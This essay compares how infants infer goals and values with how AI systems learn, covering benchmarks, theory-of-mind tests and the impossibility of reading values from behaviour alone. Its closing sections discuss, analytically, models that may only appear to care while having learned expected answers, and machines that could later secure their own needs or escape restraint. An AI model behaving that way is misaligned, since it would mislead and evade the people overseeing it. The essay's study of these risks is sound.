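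| Task | The ending that should be more surprising | How infants responded |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | Two objects swap places, and the agent goes to the one it had ignored | Looked longer at it (p = 0.049) |
| Multi-Agent | The original agent, rather than a new one, goes to the object the original had ignored | Tended to look longer at the new agent (p = 0.071) |
| Inaccessible-Goal | The agent abandons its usual object although it could still reach it | No difference (p = 0.891) |
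| Efficient-Agent | An agent that had taken efficient routes takes a needless detour | Looked longer at it (p = 0.008) |
| Inefficient-Agent | Neither, because the agent had always taken detours | No reliable difference (p = 0.119) |
| Instrumental-Action | The agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No difference (p = 0.853) |

Infants reacted reliably in only two of the six tasks Stojnic and colleagues gave them, the two closest to Woodward's and Gergely's experiments. Across all six tasks combined, they did not look longer at the unexpected endings. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that infants have a comprehensive understanding of agents as rational and goal-directed. The explanations for the other four tasks are reasonable (for example, a new agent is interesting in itself, and infants had never handled the key), but most of them came after the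 results.

The three neural networks had trained on thousands of videos of similar agents. Two learned to predict the agent's next movement and the third to predict the next frame. In the Goal-Directed task they responded in the opposite way to infants. Their prediction error was larger when the agent went to its usual object in a new place than when it went to a new object in the usual place, so they had learned the agent's usual destination and not its goal. They matched infants' response when an efficient agent took a detour. But they also predicted that an inefficient agent would stay inefficient, which suggests that they were extending a pattern of movement rather than predicting that agents in general move efficiently.

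These were small networks with a narrow training set. In the only training videos with a choice between two objects, both were right beside the agent. The networks' failure shows that this training was not enough, but learning might still produce the infants' expectations.

A model that starts with those expectations does far better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes one that assumes agents have preferences among objects and pursue them with varying efficiency. It learns each agent's preferences and efficiency from the first eight scenes, using hierarchical priors like those in the marbles model. On the full benchmark, it picked out the implausible ending in 99.7% of the tests of whether an agent keeps its preference, while the three networks did so in 26% to 48%.

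The Bayesian model had two advantages. It received a description of where everything was, so it never had to find agents or objects in an image, and its designers built in the distinction that the test measured. It scored 99.7% on inaccessible goals and 98.5% on instrumental actions, where eleven-month-olds showed no reliable preference. The benchmark's correct answers come from adults' interpretation of the infant literature, and the model matches those answers more closely than infants do.

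*AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark with three-dimensional scenes, found the same pattern. A model that used inverse planning generalised to new kinds of scene better than a neural network, but it needed an accurate reconstruction of each scene and a built-in model of physics.

### More recent models

Later tests use richer scenes and much larger models. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a model uses video, sound, digital records and past behaviour to infer the goal of a person wearing a camera. People chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best vision-language model did so 84% of the time. When models had to suggest goals without a list, only 55% of their suggestions were relevant, so recognising a plausible goal is evidently much easier than thinking of one.

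A system can also score highly without being coherent. If someone predicts actions and infers desires with a single model of other minds, her predictions and inferences should be consistent, as in the barrier example. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Muchovej and three co-workers tested GPT-4o for this consistency. They described a character standing next to a box, with a basket fifty steps away, and varied which fruit each contained, which fruit the character liked and what the character believed. They asked GPT-4o which container the character would go to, used Bayes' rule to work out what those predictions implied about the character's mind, and compared the result with what GPT-4o inferred directly.

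The two did not correlate positively. In an equivalent problem about films, the correlation was close to zero for beliefs (0.03) but 0.57 for desires. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no coherent model of other minds. That seems right for beliefs, but the correlation for desires is too high to support their statement that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. GPT-4o was also consistent in more than 80% of the film cases on a looser test, which required only that the inferred mental state would lead it to predict the original action. And because GPT-4o is a 2024 model, these results don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 behave.

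An observer who misjudges what a person believes will misjudge what she wants. A woman who walks to an empty cupboard may want biscuits that she thinks are still there. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tracks how the ability to infer beliefs develops during the training of two families of language model. The models read stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes without another character's knowledge, and then completed a sentence about where that character would look for it.

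Only the larger models that were also trained on a great deal of text did better than chance, and they did so late in training. Even the best one, with 13 billion parameters, was easily misled by wording. If the last sentence used "thinks", the model was more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, even when she had watched the object move. People often use "thinks" when somebody is wrong, so the model had probably learned this pattern and relied on it too much.

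### Why behaviour alone can't reveal values

So far, every successful observer has started with a model of how agents plan. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner needs some such assumption, however much behaviour it observes.

The barrier example shows the problem, because the probability of a jump depends on β(R − C), and that product stays the same if both factors change sign. An agent with β = −4 and every reward and cost reversed would hate reaching the target, enjoy the effort of jumping and reliably choose the option it liked least. It would still jump the same barriers, and so would an agent with no preferences that followed a script for when to jump.

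Armstrong and Mindermann state this generally. A person has a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R. At least three absurd pairs always fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes whichever action pays most at this moment | 1 for doing exactly what the person does, 0 for anything else |
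| Takes whichever action pays least at this moment | −1 for doing exactly what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

More observation doesn't help, because each pair predicts everything the person would do in every situation. The usual remedy in such cases is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and show that this fails too:

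1. Any pair that fits, including the true one, produces the person's behaviour. Its program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines are enough to build any of the three absurd pairs.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A few extra lines of code will also reverse both the true planner and the true reward, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from what she most wants to avoid.

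The true pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. One experiment found that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and they ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest description. Even with these qualifications, simplicity is not enough to identify the true pair, because the mirror image is a problem in any language that can express "the opposite of" briefly.

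### Whether infants' assumptions would be enough

To break the tie, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In the barrier example, the learner only needs to assume that β is positive, meaning that agents tend to do what gets them what they want. This rules out the mirror image, so jumping a higher barrier is evidence of a stronger desire. Infants' expectation that agents act efficiently has the same effect.

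Assuming that people act efficiently does not rule out the explanation that someone wants only to make the exact movements she makes, since she would be perfectly efficient at that. Woodward's infants made a second assumption that does rule it out, because they took a reach to be directed at the toy rather than at following a particular path. Liu's formula likewise assigns reward to the state an agent reaches, and actions only subtract from it. Together, the two assumptions explain why an infant can learn a preference from a handful of events.

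These assumptions would help a machine work out which toy someone is reaching for, but they are much less useful for inferring values. People systematically forget, procrastinate, give in to temptation and misjudge risks. A learner that assumed efficiency would conclude that a man who keeps failing to give up smoking doesn't want to stop. Many existing methods allow for random mistakes, as β does, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes in the same direction still mislead those methods. A learner that drops the assumption of efficiency can't choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. It needs an assumption between these two extremes, in the form of a fairly detailed account of how people go wrong.

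Adults seem to have a prior for inferring goals from behaviour. They often call each other irrational, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share priors they did not learn from observation. The argument is sound if "observation" means watching behaviour from outside. But a child also has her own wants and can notice when she fails to act on them. She could start with the single prior that other people are like her, rather than a long list of priors, and learn the rest from her own case. This would not help a machine whose motives are nothing like a person's.

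The problem arises even in an ordinary poker game. Alice holds a full house with kings, which only four tens would beat, and Bob is betting confidently. If she calls, she may want to win his money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. A rational player could therefore make the same move for opposite rewards. In practice, an observer would also see what she did on other evenings, but he would already be using assumptions about people to interpret those evenings.

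### Concepts before values

An observer with the right assumptions about planning can still misread a person's goals if he assumes that she sees the situation as he does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes she knows what the lane is for might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

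The same problem can lead an observer to infer the opposite of someone's real preference. Alice likes a bakery better than a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

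Rane and colleagues' solution is to infer her reward R together with her *construal*, which is her simplified picture of how the world works:

P(R, T′ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T′) × P(R, T′)

Here T′ is what she believes will follow from each action, which may differ from the true dynamics, T. They also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by using T when she is using T′:

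loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T′)

R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. When a person plans far ahead, even a small misunderstanding of how she sees the world could therefore lead to a large loss, although the formula gives the worst case, not the typical one.

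They tested the idea in simulated mazes, where travellers could pass through the lighter squares in blue blocks. Some simulated travellers understood this, and others treated every block as solid. One who didn't understand preferred a pink goal, but could reach it in only one of three mazes and settled for a yellow goal in the other two. A standard program that inferred only rewards wrongly inferred with high confidence that the traveller preferred yellow. A program that inferred both rewards and the traveller's construal of the maze correctly identified the preference for pink. When 100 people watched the same journeys, their judgements were much closer to the second program's.

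The one maze with an open route to the pink goal made it possible to infer the traveller's preference. If the traveller had gone to yellow every time, "prefers yellow" and "prefers pink but can't see the way" would have fitted equally well. Adding construals makes priors more important because it gives a learner more ways to explain the same behaviour.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to AI in general, and hold that people and machines need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. An infant's early concepts bear on values because they narrow the goals she might attribute to other people. A child and her parents both divide the world into objects, agents and places, so when she sees her father search for his keys, she doesn't need to consider that he might be looking for the left half of the keys and part of the table.

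Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested a related idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their learning programs chose among actions described in words and received rewards based on how people had judged those actions. Programs that represented the similarities between actions more as people do made fewer bad choices while learning and generalised better. This is probably because a learner that represents lying to a friend and misleading a friend as similar can apply a lesson about one to the other. But the rewards came straight from people's judgements, so the experiment skips the step that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be difficult.

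### Learning values from text

A language model learns about human values mainly from what people write, including what they say they want and the excuses they make. Writing is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, and the learner has to make assumptions, such as that a statement is sincere. But people also write about each other's motives and mistakes, and a model that learns to predict these judgements can pick up people's normative assumptions along with their values. An engineer doesn't have to list those assumptions, but somebody still has to decide to trust them.

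A learner can know what people value without being motivated by it, as a successful con artist knows what his victims want. Inverse planning estimates another agent's reward, but nothing in the formula makes the learner adopt that reward as its own. In humans, innate drives such as sympathy may provide the motivation. Developers of language models try to instil it through further training, but good behaviour afterwards doesn't show that they have succeeded.

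The poker problem also arises when the player is a machine. Suppose a model gives considerate answers to a set of moral dilemmas. The answers fit equally well whether the model cares about the people in the dilemmas or has only learned what answers such dilemmas call for. Engineers, unlike Bob, can look inside the model. Armstrong and Mindermann show that two programs for playing Alice's hand could make the same call while one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour, so reading the code would reveal what she was after. But that works only if a variable named after Bob's behaviour actually tracks his behaviour, and the units in a neural network have no names.

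## Where the comparison between infants and machines breaks down

Parents already teach morals to minds that start out very unlike their own. Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, asks whether the same methods would work on robots. Anyone who answers yes is arguing by analogy, and the argument has this form:

1. Infants have some feature F, such as patient parents or an innate drive, and they end up with an outcome O, such as honesty.
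2. F leads to O in infants under certain conditions.
3. Machines meet those conditions too.
4. A machine with F would therefore end up with O.

Some arguments conclude that machines can't reach an outcome without a certain feature because infants can't. Others conclude that infants could reach an outcome without a certain feature because a network did. All of these arguments assume that infants and machines share the conditions that matter. A difference between the two blocks an inference only if it changes one of those conditions, and most differences don't. Infants have eyelids and networks don't, for example, but nobody thinks this affects whether a network can learn about hidden objects.

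### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich say that modern language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the ratio is:

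(20 × 10¹² / 1.3) / (50 × 10⁶) ≈ 300,000

At ten million words a year, a child would need about 1.5 million years to hear as much.

The success of a language model trained on 300,000 times as much data as a child gets doesn't show that a child could learn without a strong prior. Even if children need such a prior, a machine with that much data may not.

Infants and language models also learn from different kinds of data. Young infants can't use text or much speech, but they have sight, touch and people who respond to them. A language model learns from text written by people who already divide the world into objects, agents and places. Someone who writes "her keys were still under the cushion", for example, already has object permanence. If a model trained on such sentences reasons well about hidden objects, this shows that a learner can get the concept from text, but not that it could get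 it by watching the world.

The gap is also not a fixed multiple, because children become better at learning words. Frank modelled the odds that a child says a particular word:

odds = e^(θ − δ), where θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

Here δ is the word's difficulty, t the child's age, a₀ a reference age, ξ the child's basic efficiency and H a constant for waking hours. If experience counts equally at every age, κ is 1, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. In five datasets covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1.

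Some of this acceleration may come from maturing memory and faster processing rather than better priors. The data are also parents' reports of what their children say, so they partly measure how well the children can talk. But the difference is too large to treat a small network as a slow toddler and predict how it would do with a few more years of input. *A retrospective analysis* found that models trained on up to 100 million words do not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax, and that going from 10 million words to 100 million helped less than one might expect. In *Baby Scale* (2026), networks trained on transcripts from individual children improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

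Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich make the best case that engineers can close the gap between infants and machines. They attribute the gap entirely to the prior knowledge children bring. After training only on random programs, their network learned to predict English from relatively little text. However, none of their tests showed that the network knew what the words referred to.

### Infancy as pretraining

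Horses and chickens can walk on the day they are born, but human babies take about a year. The usual explanation is that a narrow pelvis, or limits on what the mother's body can supply, forces an early birth while the brain is still immature. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, reject this explanation. They cite a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, in which human newborns' brains are not especially immature. Brain scans of newborns also show many of the networks that adults have.

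Cusack and colleagues propose that babies are helpless for so long because they are doing what engineers call *pretraining*. Engineers first train a large network to predict parts of its input, and only later train it for particular tasks. The first stage produces a *foundation model*, which can learn new tasks from far fewer examples. On this theory, infants spend their first months building representations that they do not yet use to categorize things or choose actions. The researchers cite simulated agents that adapt to new motor tasks more easily if they first watch without acting. The researchers also predict that additional brain systems, perhaps including the frontal lobes for choosing actions, become involved once the helpless period ends.

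In *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) reply that babies act on purpose from the start. Within weeks, they cry in ways that bring caregivers to them. Between two and five months, they begin making sounds specifically to get adults to answer. By three months, their own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do. Zettersten and colleagues also argue that if a long period of pretraining helped, babies who walk early should be worse off later, but early walkers tend to talk early too.

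The argument from early walking is weak, because a baby who develops quickly in general would do both sooner. The evidence about goals is much better, and it rules out a stage in which infants' learning is unconnected to their actions. But Cusack and colleagues had already accepted that infants learn actively and that caregivers' responses probably reward them. Infants could still learn most of what they know about objects by watching, so the comparison with pretraining may be roughly right for concepts.

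The comparison is much less useful for values. A baby wants things before she knows much about anything, whereas a language model learns about the world before developers train it to pursue goals. How children's values develop is therefore poor evidence about what will happen when developers give goals to a network that already has adult concepts.

### Pretraining as evolution

Some writers think pretraining is more like evolution. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a network picks up a pattern from its input text without changing its weights. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's *The Darwinian mind of the machine* describes the training of language models as very fast evolution. In a post reprinted by MarketNews, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to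 avoid starting from scratch.

What we compare pretraining to affects the dispute about innateness. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, a concept that a network acquires during pretraining corresponds to an innate one, so the network's success is no evidence about what a child could learn after birth.

Evolution can pass on only what fits in a genome of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, while a network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about 2,700 times as many. Pretraining can fill those weights with particular facts that no baby is born knowing, such as the capital of Peru. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also calls human evolution a bad analogy for AI training, in reply to people who use the analogy to predict a sudden jump in what AI can do.

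Pretraining seems to fill part of evolution's role and part of childhood's. Engineers could separate the two by first searching for good starting weights without using facts about the world, and then training the network on about as much data as a child gets. McCoy and Griffiths did something similar on a small scale with language. With such a network, researchers can tell which stage a concept came from, which they usually can't do with a model trained on the internet.

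### Who directs the learning

A toddler with a new toy may bang it on the floor, watch another child use it or listen to her father explain it. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) divide the abilities involved into three systems. System A learns by observing and System B by acting. System M, for *meta-control*, directs attention and switches between the other two in response to signals such as prediction errors, another person's direct gaze or pain.

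Observation (System A) gives a learner a simpler picture of the world and lets it predict what its actions will do, so it needs less trial and error. Action (System B) brings in more useful data and helps the learner separate causes from coincidences. Dupoux and colleagues propose that the basic rules of System M are innate, even though much of what A and B contain is learned.

With current models, people do System M's job by choosing the data, the order of training and the objective. We therefore can't always infer what machines need from the biases infants have, because a bias may help only a learner that can act on it. For example, a preference for surprising events is useful to a baby who can take a second look, but not to a network if engineers have already decided what video comes next.

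Dupoux and colleagues also say that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. This is usually true of a model's weights, but an AI agent can learn in other ways. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as learning if it updates its weights, its stored information or both. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave models with frozen weights a memory that turned feedback on each task into written rules. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the other's memory than with none, whereas children can't copy each other's experience so directly.

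Freezing a model's weights after release is partly a choice, and one that parents don't have with a child. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that update their own weights after release, and argues that the main drawback is that they lose their certification. Safety reviews and tests apply to one set of weights, so their results may no longer hold once the weights change.

To build a learner that directs itself, Dupoux and colleagues propose a search at two levels:

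A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

choose φ to minimise L(A₀…A_K, B₀…B_K)

Here φ acts as a genome, specifying the starting state of all three systems. A and B learn during a simulated life, while M stays fixed. At the end, L scores the whole life, and an outer search uses the scores to improve φ. People design only the environments and L.

This is the most complete plan for removing the difference, but it would take a great deal of computation because each life gives the outer search only one data point. A search over a million lives with a million observations each would have to process 10¹² observations. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, though they give no calculation to support this. They also warn that a learner with more control over its own learning is harder to keep to its intended goals.

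### Advanced abilities without the basic ones

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a computer-checkable language, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day. Yet the video model V-JEPA 2, without extra training, quickly loses track of a moving ball once it is hidden. Children learn about hidden balls many years before they can follow any proof.

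However, Claude and V-JEPA 2 are different systems, so this contrast doesn't show that any one model learned things in a strange order. A fairer test gives the same model many tasks. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from Colombia, Canada and Germany with models that read text and images.

| Task | How the models did | What was hard for children and for models |
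|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every item kept for analysis right | Children struggled with fractions and multiplication, models with counting objects in pictures |
| Words and sentences | Relatively well | Similar kinds of sentence were hard for both |
| Other people's beliefs and emotions | Larger models made errors more like those of abler children | Some kinds of question were harder for children, but models did about equally well on each |
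| Completing a visual pattern | Even the best models struggled | How closely errors matched depended on the model |
| Mentally rotating a shape | All models were close to chance | Children found flat shapes easier, models solid ones |

The last difference may mean little, since the models were mostly guessing. Across the six tasks, more capable models tended to struggle where children did, although their pattern of difficulty matched the children's less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. The results don't cover the newest models or children under five.

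The comparison does undermine using the stages of child development to describe machines. If a child can multiply fractions, a teacher can safely assume that she can count the ducks in a picture, but the same assumption about a model could be wrong. It therefore means little to say that a model has the mind of a seven-year-old. Similarly, a sophisticated answer to a moral dilemma does not show that a model has the simple concern for other people that usually comes first in children.

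Engineers could train models in the order children learn. This seems to help with head-camera video, but Frank reports that arranging children's language input by age or simplicity has not improved language models. A more promising remedy is to find each gap and fill it, as extra training did for V-JEPA 2's gap with hidden balls. If engineers can do this for every basic ability, the order of training won't matter much in the end, but they first have to know which abilities are missing.

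### Growing up weak

A baby can't feed herself or keep herself warm, and she remains weaker than her caregivers for years. Zettersten and colleagues suggest that this long dependence gives humans time for social learning. Newborns' smiles and eye contact help recruit caregivers, and babies learn from the caregivers' responses what their own actions can do.

An infant's dependence on other people probably matters less for her concepts than for her values. A learner that expects hidden objects to vanish will make bad predictions whatever its body is like, and it can learn from those errors. Two very different learners in the same world could therefore arrive at much the same concept of an object. But a learner can predict well without caring about other people, so prediction errors won't teach it to care. A child changes her behaviour because of how other people react, and she minds their reactions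 because she depends on those people and has innate drives that make their approval rewarding.

The fact that good parenting helps children become good doesn't show that the same treatment would produce good machines. Kindness affects a child as it does partly because of how her brain works. Parents can see the kindness and its results, but not the brain processes that connect them, so it is easy to forget that a machine would need some equivalent. How a machine responds to the same treatment depends on what its designers built and how they trained it.

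A child's mistakes are also less dangerous because she is weak. Adults can stop a two-year-old who hits people, and she isn't good at hiding what she wants. By the time developers train a language model's values, it has been trained on a lot of text about how people deceive and manipulate each other, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of its motives than a toddler's is of hers.

Parents also have a different aim from developers. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science describes how caregivers must balance guidance with autonomy and help those they care for to form their own goals. Parents can accept that their daughter may reject some of their values, partly because she will grow up to be about as powerful as other adults, who can restrain her if necessary. The developers of a much more powerful machine could not count on people being able to restrain it.

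Engineers could try to recreate dependence by giving a machine a body and needs. Dupoux and colleagues include energy levels and pain among the signals that could guide an autonomous learner. They warn that such signals can mislead a learner, as they do in human addiction, and that a machine with something like pain or fear might have moral status. A machine with needs would also have a reason to secure what it needs for itself once it could.

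A better argument for doing without dependence altogether is that developers have far more power over a model than parents have over a baby. They can copy it, test it in thousands of situations, look inside it and undo changes that go wrong. They can also limit what it can do until they have tested its values. These are real advantages, but we can't learn from childhood whether they are enough, because no parent has had them.
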